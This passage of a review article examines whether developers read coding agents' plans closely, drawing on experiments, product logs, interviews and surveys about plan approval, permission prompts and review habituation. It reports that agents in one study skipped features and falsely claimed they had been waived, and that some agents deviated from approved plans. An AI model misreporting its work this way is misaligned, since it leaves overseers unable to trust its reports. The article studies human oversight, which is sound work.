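| Existing tests added at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for DeepSeek-V3, and to a very low level for DeepSeek-R1 |
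| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, with almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose across the models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan. The best evidence is from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which performed only slightly worse without a plan but noticeably worse with one that left out reproducing the bug. These models tended to reproduce bugs without instructions, but did so less consistently when the plan omitted that step. If the same holds for plans written for a particular task, a reader who cuts the tests from a plan to save time could make the agent perform worse than it would with no plan.

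The DeepSeek-R1 results are weaker evidence for this conclusion. The model formatted its tool calls incorrectly on 349 issues when reproduction was removed from the plan, but it did the same on 413 issues when the only change was a harmless request for a summary at the end. Its failures may reflect sensitivity to any change in the prompt more than the quality of the plan.

Agents may instead drift because the plan loses influence as the conversation fills up with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate, which supports this explanation, but compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other models, the reminders may have helped by keeping the agent focused on the repair, which the compliance score would mostly not measure.

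Luck affects all of these results. Even with the standard plan, repeated runs of the same model differed by statistically significant amounts. GPT-5 mini resolved 34 issues without a plan after failing to resolve them with one. When Liu and colleagues counted only the issues it had consistently failed to resolve with the standard plan, that number fell to 4. The count also fell from 28 to 16 for Devstral-small, from 23 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 11 to 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

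In the remaining cases, the plan seems to have done real harm. The agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote an incorrect test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have memorized some of these fixes in training.

### Does following the plan lead to success?

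For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that resolved the issue complied with the plan significantly more than runs that failed. The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was more likely to get wrong. Failure can also lower compliance, because an agent whose run breaks down early never reaches validation.

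Liu and colleagues now advise against maximizing compliance with a plan, because agents sometimes do better when they adapt it. Thangarajah and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 16,991 runs by Liu's team as showing that plan quality and compliance are "the primary drivers" of success, but the current results don't support so strong a claim.

They also found that agents override a plan that conflicts with their habits. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small usually wrote the test first anyway. That probably did no harm. But a reviewer's correction may also ask for something the agent would not normally do, and it would be worrying if agents dropped those corrections most often. Liu and colleagues did not test whether they do, but Felder and colleagues traced reviewers' requests into the finished code.

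On SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by an average of 13 percent. The agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and often spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching. At least one model had resolved each of the 31 issues with the standard plan, so they are a poor basis for judging whether that plan works better than the alternatives.

The study's plan was also very different from the ones that people approve. It was a generic workflow, identical for every issue, with an instruction to find the bug but no suggestion of where to look. Because it included no details of the request or the codebase, it couldn't contain mistakes about either, and a reviewer would have found little to correct. In the "no plan" condition, the prompt contained no workflow, but the model could still plan in its own reasoning. The four models are small or dated by late 2026, and newer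 ones may depend less on such instructions.

### Plan mode with the recommended answers

For Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), a researcher gave the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5, running each model once in default mode and once in plan mode. The prompt asked for a small document portal where users log in, upload files, search and comment, and where administrators manage the users. Whenever plan mode offered a choice, the researcher took the recommended or top option. The researcher therefore added almost nothing to the plans, which makes them a fair stand-in for unread plans.

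Datadog's scanners checked the six finished applications for security and quality problems. Claude's code-review feature then looked for deeper flaws. It ran on Sonnet 5, which was also one of the models being tested.

| Model | Security flaws found by scanning the code (default, plan) | Code-quality problems (default, plan) | What the code review found in the plan version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 1, 0 | 14, 8 | Users could not download documents at all |
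| Composer 2.5 | 29, 2 | 37, 11 | If nobody set a secret key, the application used one written in its code, which would let an attacker pose as an administrator |
| GPT 5.5 | 2, 3 | 5, 4 | A leak of password-reset codes was gone, but subtler flaws had appeared |

The scanners found 5 security flaws in the plan versions and 32 in the others, but the Composer 2.5 application accounts for the whole net difference. Its plan version also had the most dangerous flaw in any of the six versions. The researcher concluded that plan mode had no meaningful link to more secure code.

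All six applications had another serious flaw that let any logged-in user open, download or comment on anyone else's documents. The prompt did not say that documents should be private. The planning sessions covered topics such as the web framework, database software and hosting, but not who could see a document. A developer who read the plans closely might have noticed the omission, but the experiment did not include such a review.

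The experiment has only one application per model in each mode, so it is too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The comparison of the two Sonnet 5 applications is also unreliable. The researcher says plan mode added defenses that the default version lacked, such as limits on repeated login attempts, but had already described those defenses in the default version. Datadog sells security products, including the scanners in the test, so it benefits if readers believe that agents' code needs security checks, but it has no obvious interest in whether plan mode works.

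### A critic agent in place of most of the reading

A second agent can also review the plan and involve a person only when a question remains. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, made this review part of a longer process. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their documentation, including grep (which searches text), less (which displays files) and make (which builds software from source code).

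One agent first turned the documentation into a checklist of features and a set of tests. Another designed the program and wrote an implementation plan, which listed every point that the documentation left out or left ambiguous. A human operator received these points with the agent's suggested answers and decided each one. A critic agent then checked the design and the plan against the documentation and the checklist, and the planning agent revised them until the critic had no more objections. Coding began only after this review. Other agents audited the finished program, first for missing or incorrect features and then for security.

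The researchers fuzzed both the AI-written programs and the latest human-written versions, feeding them large amounts of random or altered input to see whether they crashed or hung. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones.

This is an impressive result for the process as a whole, but it can't show how much the plan contributed. Every AI-written program went through every stage, so there was no version without the plan, the critic or the operator. The later stages alone might explain the difference. The AI-written version of make, for example, went through more than 20 rounds of the first audit and 14 of the security audit. Shafique and colleagues justify the planning stage by citing Jiang and colleagues' work on Self-Planning, so they assumed the benefit of planning and did not test it.

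Fuzzing also counts only crashes and hangs, not wrong results. The AI-written version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, avoided one crash partly because it silently discards accented and other non-ASCII characters that a user types. The AI-written make passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits before the researchers found that it could build little beyond a simple program. They spent about another week fixing it before the final tests.

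Their account of the planning stage is more informative about plans than the failure counts. The designs rarely needed major revision, and most of the effort went into resolving ambiguities in the documentation. But many important ambiguities appeared only during coding, when features interacted or the agent had to make a concrete choice. Neither the critic nor the operator could have resolved those from the plan.

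The agents also departed from plans that were right. The plan for `less` correctly identified a scrolling mechanism that several options needed, but the coding agent never built it, so the program accepted those options and ignored them. In all, eleven options had no effect, and this went unnoticed through four rounds of auditing and a set of tests in which 1,217 of 1,221 passed. Agents working on the programs also often skipped a feature and claimed that it had been waived, when the plan contained no waiver and the operator had not approved one.

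## How carefully do developers read plans before approving them?

Human approval can prevent an error only if the reader reads the passage that contains it and notices the error. The earlier worked example assumed that readers catch half of the errors visible in a plan, but that figure was invented. Evidence from ordinary work can't supply the real figure, because nobody knows how many errors those plans contained, but it does give some idea of how much developers read.

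Some of this evidence comes from product logs, which show the button a person pressed but not what they read first. The rest is self-reported in interviews and surveys, where researchers can ask about reading directly, but the answers depend on people's memory and their willingness to admit that they skim.

### Approved plans at Atlassian

Atlassian has published logs that follow agents' plans from the ticket to the merged code. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) describes HULA, a system Atlassian built into Jira, its ticket-tracking tool, for its own staff. An engineer chooses a ticket, and a planning agent lists the files that need to change and then describes the change to each one. The engineer can edit the list and the plan, or add instructions and ask for a new version. A coding agent starts work only after the engineer approves.

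Atlassian opened HULA to 260 staff in July 2024 and had extended it to 2,600 by mid-September. The logs cover two months of use:

| Stage | Tickets | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Pull request merged | 56 | 59% |

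Engineers approved 82 percent of the plans, but only about 13 percent of the approved plans (56 of 433) led to merged code. The low merge rate alone doesn't establish that they approved many bad plans without reading them.

An offline test seems to support that conclusion. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran HULA with no human input on 369 internal tickets that engineers had already completed. On average, the planner found only 30 percent of the files the engineers had changed, compared with 86 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Atlassian's tickets were much shorter than those in SWE-bench Verified, and many probably relied on information the team had shared in meetings or chats. If the plans in live use were equally incomplete, careful readers should have objected to many of them.

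Engineers may have read the plans carefully without it showing in these figures. They don't separate plans that engineers edited before approving, for example by adding three missing files, from plans approved unchanged. Approval also committed an engineer to very little, because the next step was only to look at generated code, which no colleague would see unless the engineer opened a pull request. For 281 tickets, engineers got the code but did not open a pull request through HULA, so much of the critical reading may have happened when they read the code. Engineers could also move the code to a branch, a separate working copy of the codebase, and finish it by hand, so the logs may not include some of the work that reached users this way.

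The 94 plans without approval are just as hard to interpret. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted anyone who did not continue to the next step as having dropped out, so an engineer who read a plan and rejected it is recorded the same way as one who forgot about it.

The researchers also sent a survey to 146 people who had used HULA to generate code, and who must therefore have approved at least one plan. Of the 109 who replied, only 41 percent agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the ticket, and 36 percent that the changes matched how they would have done the job themselves. So some people probably approved plans that they had doubts about. The survey figures aren't directly comparable with the approval rate, because they are shares of people giving a general opinion, many of whom gave a neutral answer, while the approval rate is a share of plans. Approving a doubtful plan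 to see what code the agent writes is also reasonable when the code is easy to discard.

HULA ran on GPT-4, which newer models have superseded. A current agent would presumably write better plans and turn more of them into usable code, so the 13 percent figure is weak evidence about today's tools. But an approval rate is ambiguous in the same ways whichever model wrote the plan.

### Users reject plans far more often than commands

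Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject only 3 percent of permission prompts, which are requests to carry out a single action, such as running a command. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, similarly reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts.

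The 39 percent rejection rate is probably the best evidence that people don't approve plans automatically, but it is a single figure with no sample size or definition of "reject". Claude Code's approval prompt includes an option to keep planning, so a user who liked the plan but wanted one more test may count as having rejected it. One task could then produce several rejections. If every rejected plan came back revised, and each version had the same 39 percent chance of rejection, users would see about 1.6 versions for each one they approved. Differences in counting could also explain why Atlassian's engineers seem more accepting, since they could correct a plan in place and then approve it, whereas a Claude Code user may have to send it back.

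The figure also doesn't show how closely people read the 61 percent of plans they accepted. A user can read just two lines of each plan, enough to see whether it is for the right page, and accept or reject it on that basis. Anthropic also had a reason to draw the contrast, since it was arguing in the article for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

A 97 percent approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic commissioned a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than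 developers at work, because they were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, but that doesn't explain the decline during the session.

Many users no longer see most of these permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have at some point either used that setting or turned off repeat prompts for shell commands.

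Developers see far fewer plans than commands, which may be one reason they look at plans more closely. But the habit of clicking through command approvals can spread to plans. Felder and colleagues interviewed practitioners before building Waypoint, a tool for reviewing plans. One described answering an agent's constant requests for confirmation with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes", and no longer talking the plan through. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. Auto mode removes most of those requests, which might leave developers with more patience for plans.

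### Why people skim

In the interviews by Felder and colleagues, which rely on self-report, six of the ten practitioners said that they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply passed through the review. Five said they had accepted plans that they did not fully understand. Four were in both groups, so seven of the ten reported at least one of these behaviors.

Their reasons were mostly sensible. Some accepted a plan they only partly understood because they could easily undo the change later. Others expected to inspect the result. One practitioner spent "less than five minutes" on a plan but then read the code line by line. Five minutes is enough to read an average plan from Abubakar and colleagues' sample, but it leaves little time to check the plan against the codebase. Another read one page at most, which at 500 words a page would be a little over half of an average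 plan.

The developer who reads only one page once skipped a section that would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment (the release of the software to the system where it runs). Readers can't tell in advance which sections will matter, but skipping may still have been a good policy. If such a section takes two minutes to read, skipping saves time overall as long as fewer than one in fifteen would save the reader 30 minutes.

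The practitioners also planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems, sensitive components and work that depended on other teams. They often gave small changes straight to the agent without a plan. Developers who say they skim plans may therefore be thinking mainly of plans for easy tasks.

Developers often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its approach would work. A quick reading may catch a misunderstood request, but it will seldom catch a false premise.

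Ten interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Felder and colleagues found the practitioners through their professional networks, and nine of the ten worked at large software companies. The researchers also wanted to learn what a better review tool should do, so they had reason to ask about difficulties. But people rarely exaggerate how little they read, so the practitioners probably skim more than they reported.

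### Developers who write the plan themselves

Experienced developers often don't wait for the agent to give them a plan. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience use coding agents on tasks of their own choice. Each session included 45 minutes of observed work. The developers thought aloud as they worked, so the sessions provide more evidence of their behavior than logs would.

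Eleven of the 13 developers were doing more than debugging and had to settle a design. Eight wrote their own plans, sometimes just a few steps in a prompt. One wrote a plan and had the agent polish it, and only two started from the agent's draft and revised it. So few in this group approved plans the way tool makers describe, with the agent proposing and the person deciding. Developers who write their own plan already know what it says, but they can still be wrong about the code.

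Developers also kept control by running plans in small pieces. Two had built plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Another listed the steps for a new feature and ended the prompt by telling the agent to do only the first. A developer who works this way doesn't have to understand the whole plan in advance, because they review each batch of steps separately and can check the results of the previous batch first.

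Nine of the 13 developers were working in areas they knew, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. Instead, they followed the agent's decisions and tested the running program. One of these three always reviewed the agent's plan, using general engineering knowledge to judge whether each proposed piece could be tested. This developer gave the plan more attention than the code because the code was harder to judge.

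Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 other experienced developers, who described similar habits. Half said they decided the requirements and architecture themselves. On average, respondents reported modifying the agent's code about half the time. One wrote that they took time to think through the implications of an agent's plan before giving it "a thumbs up". Of the respondents who mentioned high-level planning, 23 considered agents unsuitable for it and 13 considered them suitable. Very few mentioned plans for a single feature, but six considered agents suitable for those and three unsuitable.

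Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals don't "vibe code", which means trusting the agent and accepting its code without careful review. That conclusion is broader than their observations, which show that some experienced developers work carefully during a recorded call with a researcher. Twelve of the 13 developers they observed came from their own networks. For the survey, they emailed 4,141 people who had been active on AI-related GitHub projects, and about 6 percent responded. Developers who take pride in their methods are probably more likely to volunteer for such a study, and anyone is likely to read more closely when a researcher is watching.

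The study also dates from August to October 2025. One respondent said they had needed to break work into small tasks only a few months earlier, but newer models handled larger ones surprisingly well. Developers who run a plan six steps at a time because they don't trust the agent with more may stop doing so as agents improve.

### The plan as a stand-in for the code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. The developers were frequent users reporting on their own behavior, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers treat planning with the agent ("co-planning") as a separate form of oversight, alongside setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and reviewing the result.

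Their participants described a process closer to negotiation than approval. One would ask the agent why it needed two classes (units of code that group data with the operations on it) or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. Another, when the agent kept misunderstanding, wrote the central piece of code and put it in the plan. They did this partly to have less to review and repair later. Hardly any of them watched the agent while it worked, so the plan and the finished code were the two things they examined closely.

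Five of the 17 developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work, assuming that the agent had done what the plan described. One said that they looked at the plan, mentioned anything they disliked and did not care what the agent did in between. Felder and colleagues heard something similar from a practitioner who barely reviewed the completed code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before", though that person had used the plan to pick out the core classes worth inspecting.

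These developers do the opposite of the practitioner who spent five minutes on the plan and then read every line of code. Either approach may be reasonable, since each keeps one thorough check. It is dangerous to skim the plan because you believe code review will catch any problem, and then skim the code because the plan looked fine. A team can do this without any one person being careless, if the engineer who approves the plan and the colleague who reviews the pull request each rely on the other. We can't tell from either set of interviews how often this happens.

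Using the plan as a proxy also assumes that agents follow plans, but the experiments described earlier showed that they don't always do so. One of Felder's practitioners had seen an agent explain the requirements accurately and then omit them from the code. The developers in Dhanorkar's study mostly gave agents small tasks, where departures from the plan are easier to notice. Relying on the plan would be riskier with an agent that works for hours.

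### Care over code and care over actions

A recent survey suggests that we can't infer how carefully developers read plans from how carefully they review code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half of them used agents daily, and all of the results are self-reported.

Fifty-two percent of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The most common methods were comparing the output with the requirements (63 percent), inspecting the diff (56 percent) and trying to understand the approach behind the change (53 percent). Only 38 percent relied on automated tests. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-generated code, and half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would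 take too long.

Wu and colleagues then asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or an outside service. Overall, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent among the careful code reviewers and 67 percent among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

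If care were a general trait, careful code reviewers should have done noticeably better, even though "at least one of seven" is an easy threshold to meet and there is nothing wrong with quickly approving a routine web request. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Respondents who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70 versus 43 percent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long each person had used agents.

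The survey question that comes closest to plans asked how much autonomy people give agents in different activities. Planning ranked last of the 11 activities, with 34 percent of respondents granting high autonomy, compared with 53 percent for testing. This fits Anthropic's finding that users push back on plans more than on commands. But people who gave agents more autonomy in planning also tended to approve all seven types of action without close review more often. These developers supervise both plans and actions loosely, so their reading of plans is unlikely to make up for the commands they approve without close review.

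The most common reason developers gave for interrupting an agent, reported by 65 percent, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Fifty-one percent had interrupted one because it changed more than they had asked for. A plan should reveal many errors of this kind before coding starts. The answers don't show whether these developers had no plan, they missed the error in the plan, or the agent departed from it.

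Wu and colleagues used a non-random sample. They recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished too quickly to have read the questions properly.

### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

A developer who has approved fifty good plans may read the fifty-first less closely. The best data on this kind of change concern code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. These are records of behavior. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

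| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by about half and comments fell by 22 percent. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had become used to the agents and were inspecting their code less, probably under a growing workload. Another possible explanation is that the agents had improved. Their makers updated them during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments.

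Yu and colleagues offer several arguments, of varying strength, against the innocent explanation that agents improved. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the same contrast would appear if agents had improved. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most, but that would probably happen however closely they read, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to criticize.

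Yu and colleagues' strongest argument is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval and the calendar date did not. A better model helps everyone from the day of its release, so if better models explained the rise in approval, approval should have risen with the date. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each person gains experience as time passes. Experience may also improve the code, since a reviewer who also gives the agent its tasks can learn to write clearer requests and choose jobs the agent does well. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

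A second analysis of the same reviews makes the innocent explanation more plausible. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments that people had left on agents' code. Late comments were as long as early ones, and about as likely to mention particular pieces of code or ask for a definite change. If reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments should have become vaguer. But the analysis misses anyone who approves code without reading it, because they leave no comments.

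Even at the end, reviewers approved in fewer than half of their reviews, so "rubber-stamping" would be a strong word for what they did. Only 52 percent of them became more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews, while 28 percent became less approving and 20 percent did not change.

Plan review could follow a similar course, since developers also have repeated good experiences with plans and other work waiting. They may read plans more carefully than pull requests because they have usually just asked for the plan and remember what they wanted, whereas a pull request may come from someone else's agent. But they may also read plans less carefully, because a careless approval feels safer before the code is written. Anthropic's 39 percent is an average over all users, so it can't show whether people review differently as they gain experience. The company could track whether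 the same users reject fewer plans between their first and their hundredth, but it would also need to check whether the plans had improved, since that could also reduce rejections.

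## Do people spot bad plans in controlled experiments?

In an experiment, unlike in everyday work, researchers can establish which plans are sound and measure how often readers judge them correctly. Experiments with developers and coding plans have only just begun, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as booking flights, solving word problems and analyzing tables of data.

### Scoring a reader's trust

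Calibrated trust means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. An experiment therefore needs both good and bad plans to measure it. Suppose a reader sees ten of each. Someone who approves nine good plans and one bad one has judged 18 of the 20 correctly, or 90 percent. Someone who approves or rejects all 20 scores 50 percent.

The average score doesn't distinguish between those last two readers, and it also depends on the mix of plans. If 18 of the 20 plans were good, approving everything would score 90 percent. Comparing the share of good plans that people trust with the share of bad plans that they trust is more informative. If the two shares are equal, a reader's approval is no evidence that a plan is good. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance.

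### Six everyday tasks with plans of known quality

The most direct test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The researchers recruited 347 people online to use an AI assistant, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks. They analyzed the results of the 248 who passed attention checks. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The actions took place in a simulated environment.

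The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, with 60 to 64 people in each group. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it as written. Within each half, some could check and correct every action as the assistant carried out the plan, while the others had to accept the result.

He and colleagues chose three tasks with flawed starting plans and three with sound ones. They rated every plan, before and after editing, on a five-point scale:

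1. The plan misses some of the task's requirements.
2. It covers the requirements but breaks the rules of the plan format.
3. It covers the requirements, but at least one step would lead to the wrong kind of action.
4. It leads to the right actions, but some details are missing or wrong.
5. It covers every requirement and gives all the necessary details.

Participants also answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. The researchers then scored each answer:

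calibrated trust in the plan = 1 if (trust = yes and quality = 5) or (trust = no and quality < 5), and 0 otherwise

They scored trust in the execution in the same way, according to whether the final result was correct.

The average score for trust in the plan was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Since half of the starting plans were sound, a person who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 0.50. The 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often, 87 percent of the time. The table gives their answers for each task, followed by the effect of editing in the other two groups.

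| Task | Flaw in the starting plan | Trusted the plan (no editing allowed) | Quality at the start | Average quality after editing, in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Both trades are in one main step, so the assistant makes only one | 84% | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| TV repair booking | The last step matches none of the assistant's tools | 94% | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
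| Weekday alarms | None | 95% | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Return flight | None | 86% | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

He and colleagues found that users misplaced their trust in agents whose plans seemed plausible. The abstract's wording, that users "can easily mistrust" such agents, could be misread as meaning that they were too suspicious. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

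The scoring makes participants look somewhat worse than they were. They predicted whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers scored them on the plan's quality, and the two often differed. The credit card plan was rated only 3, yet it led to a correct result for 78 percent of the people who could neither edit nor check anything, so many of those who trusted it were right about the outcome. (This success rate seems to conflict with the paper's appendix, which says that the assistant could not complete the whole task without the missing step.) The plan for Japan received full marks, but the assistant usually then chose an unsuitable itinerary, and only 6 percent of the same group got a correct result.

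In the clearest case, the currency task, the unedited plan never produced a correct result, yet 84 percent of participants trusted it. However, ordinary reading would not reveal the mistake. The plan mentioned both trades but put them in the same main step, and to spot the error, participants had to remember from a tutorial that the assistant took only one action per step.

None of the three flawed plans came from misunderstanding the request, the kind of error a plan should reveal best. Noticing that a plan is for the wrong page of a website, for example, is much easier than what these participants had to do. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss flaws in a tidy plan, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors developers would catch.

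### Editing repaired some plans and damaged others

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing significantly improved the currency plan, which needed one step split into two. Editing significantly reduced the average quality of the TV repair plan and of all three sound plans.

He and colleagues don't establish why people made good plans worse. Participants may have removed details that the assistant needed but that looked unnecessary to a person. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed.

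The final results depended on the task. The table shows the share of people in each group whose task ended with a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
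| Return flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Being able to edit the plan significantly improved results in the currency task and worsened them in the alarm task. Even in the currency task, only about one in nine people who could edit the plan ended with both trades done. Checking the actions made a significant difference only for the trip to Japan, where people could replace the unsuitable itinerary. People who edited the plan and checked the actions had the highest average, but only by two percentage points over those who did neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

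A good plan clearly helped. Tasks ended correctly 1.8 percent of the time when the plan was rated 1 or 2, 59 percent when it was rated 3 or 4, and about 67 percent when it was rated 5. About a third of the tasks with the best plans still failed, nearly always because the assistant entered a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. Reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented those failures, but checking the actions might have.

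People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking the actions added to the workload too. Editors were less confident in the plan than people who could not edit, and those who checked actions were less confident in the execution. This is some evidence that taking part in planning does not merely reassure people. But involvement did not make people better at trusting sound plans and executions and doubting flawed ones, and on the alarm task, people who could edit were significantly worse at this.

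The experiment provides only limited evidence about coding agents. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old by current standards. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to see. The participants were members of the public whose only stake was a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and they could not return to the plan once execution had started. Coding agents can take many actions to complete one step, so the flaw in the currency plan would not be a problem for them. Developers also usually ask the agent to revise a plan instead of rearranging its steps by hand.

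He and colleagues also excluded four people who produced low-quality plans for more than three of the six tasks, which probably makes editing look slightly better than it was.

### People often prefer the less helpful plan

A developer can ask an agent for two plans and choose between them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can pick the better plan. Its 126 participants answered math word problems and trivia questions that took several steps, using a calculator or a web search. For each of 300 questions, the researchers had a language model write two plans that explained how to find the answer without giving it away.

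Participants first chose which of two plans they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice, and had three minutes to answer. The preferred plan was the one most people chose, and the helpful plan was the one people did better with, measured by whether their first answer was correct and how long a correct answer took.

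A simple average would be unfair to a plan that happened to go to weaker participants. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, the model for accuracy is:

probability of a correct first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the person's skill, *β* is how hard the question is with that plan, and *γ* is how sharply the chance of success changes with skill. A similar equation models the time taken. Since both plans were for the same question, the one with the lower *β* was more helpful.

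Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0 percent of the math questions and 55.7 percent of the trivia questions, counting a tied vote as half. Choosing at random would give 50 percent. In 129 of the 300 cases, most people preferred the plan that helped less.

The true agreement may be somewhat higher. The researchers collected about seven attempts per plan, so chance must have decided which plan counted as more helpful in some of the closer cases, which pulls the agreement toward 50 percent. But Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on which plan counted as more helpful. Because participants received a plan at random, the researchers could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the one they had rejected. Both groups were about equally accurate and fast.

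Some of the wrong choices were understandable. One math problem asked for a basketball player's average number of three-point shots per game. Most people preferred a plan that started with her points for the whole season, perhaps because it was more familiar, over one that worked with a single game from the start. Only 30 percent of those who used the more popular plan answered correctly on the first try, compared with everyone who used the other. In a trivia question, people preferred a plan that found a country in one search, but the search returned an irrelevant page, which would have been hard to foresee without trying it. Everyone who followed the rejected plan, which used two smaller searches, succeeded.

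That last difficulty applies to software as well, since a plan may depend on how a tool or another system behaves. The figures don't transfer to software, though, because the participants carried out the plans themselves. A coding agent carries out its own plan, and a plan that is easy for a person may not suit an agent. When the researchers had a GPT-4o agent follow the same plans, the one people preferred was better for the agent in 55.3 percent of the math questions and 49.0 percent of the trivia questions. But the participants hadn't been asked to choose a plan for an agent, and they were choosing between two plans that were usually both correct, which is a finer judgment than noticing that a plan is wrong.

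### Feeling in control and finding errors

The nearest earlier experiment to programming involved data analysis. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, recruited 18 people who regularly analyzed data in Python. Each used three systems, all based on GPT-4 Turbo:

- **Conversational:** the model wrote and ran code for the whole task at once, and the person asked for changes in follow-up messages.
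- **Phasewise:** the model listed its assumptions about the data, then a plan for the whole task, then the code. The person could edit each before going on.
- **Stepwise:** the model worked through the task in small steps, and the person could edit the assumptions and the code for each step before the next.

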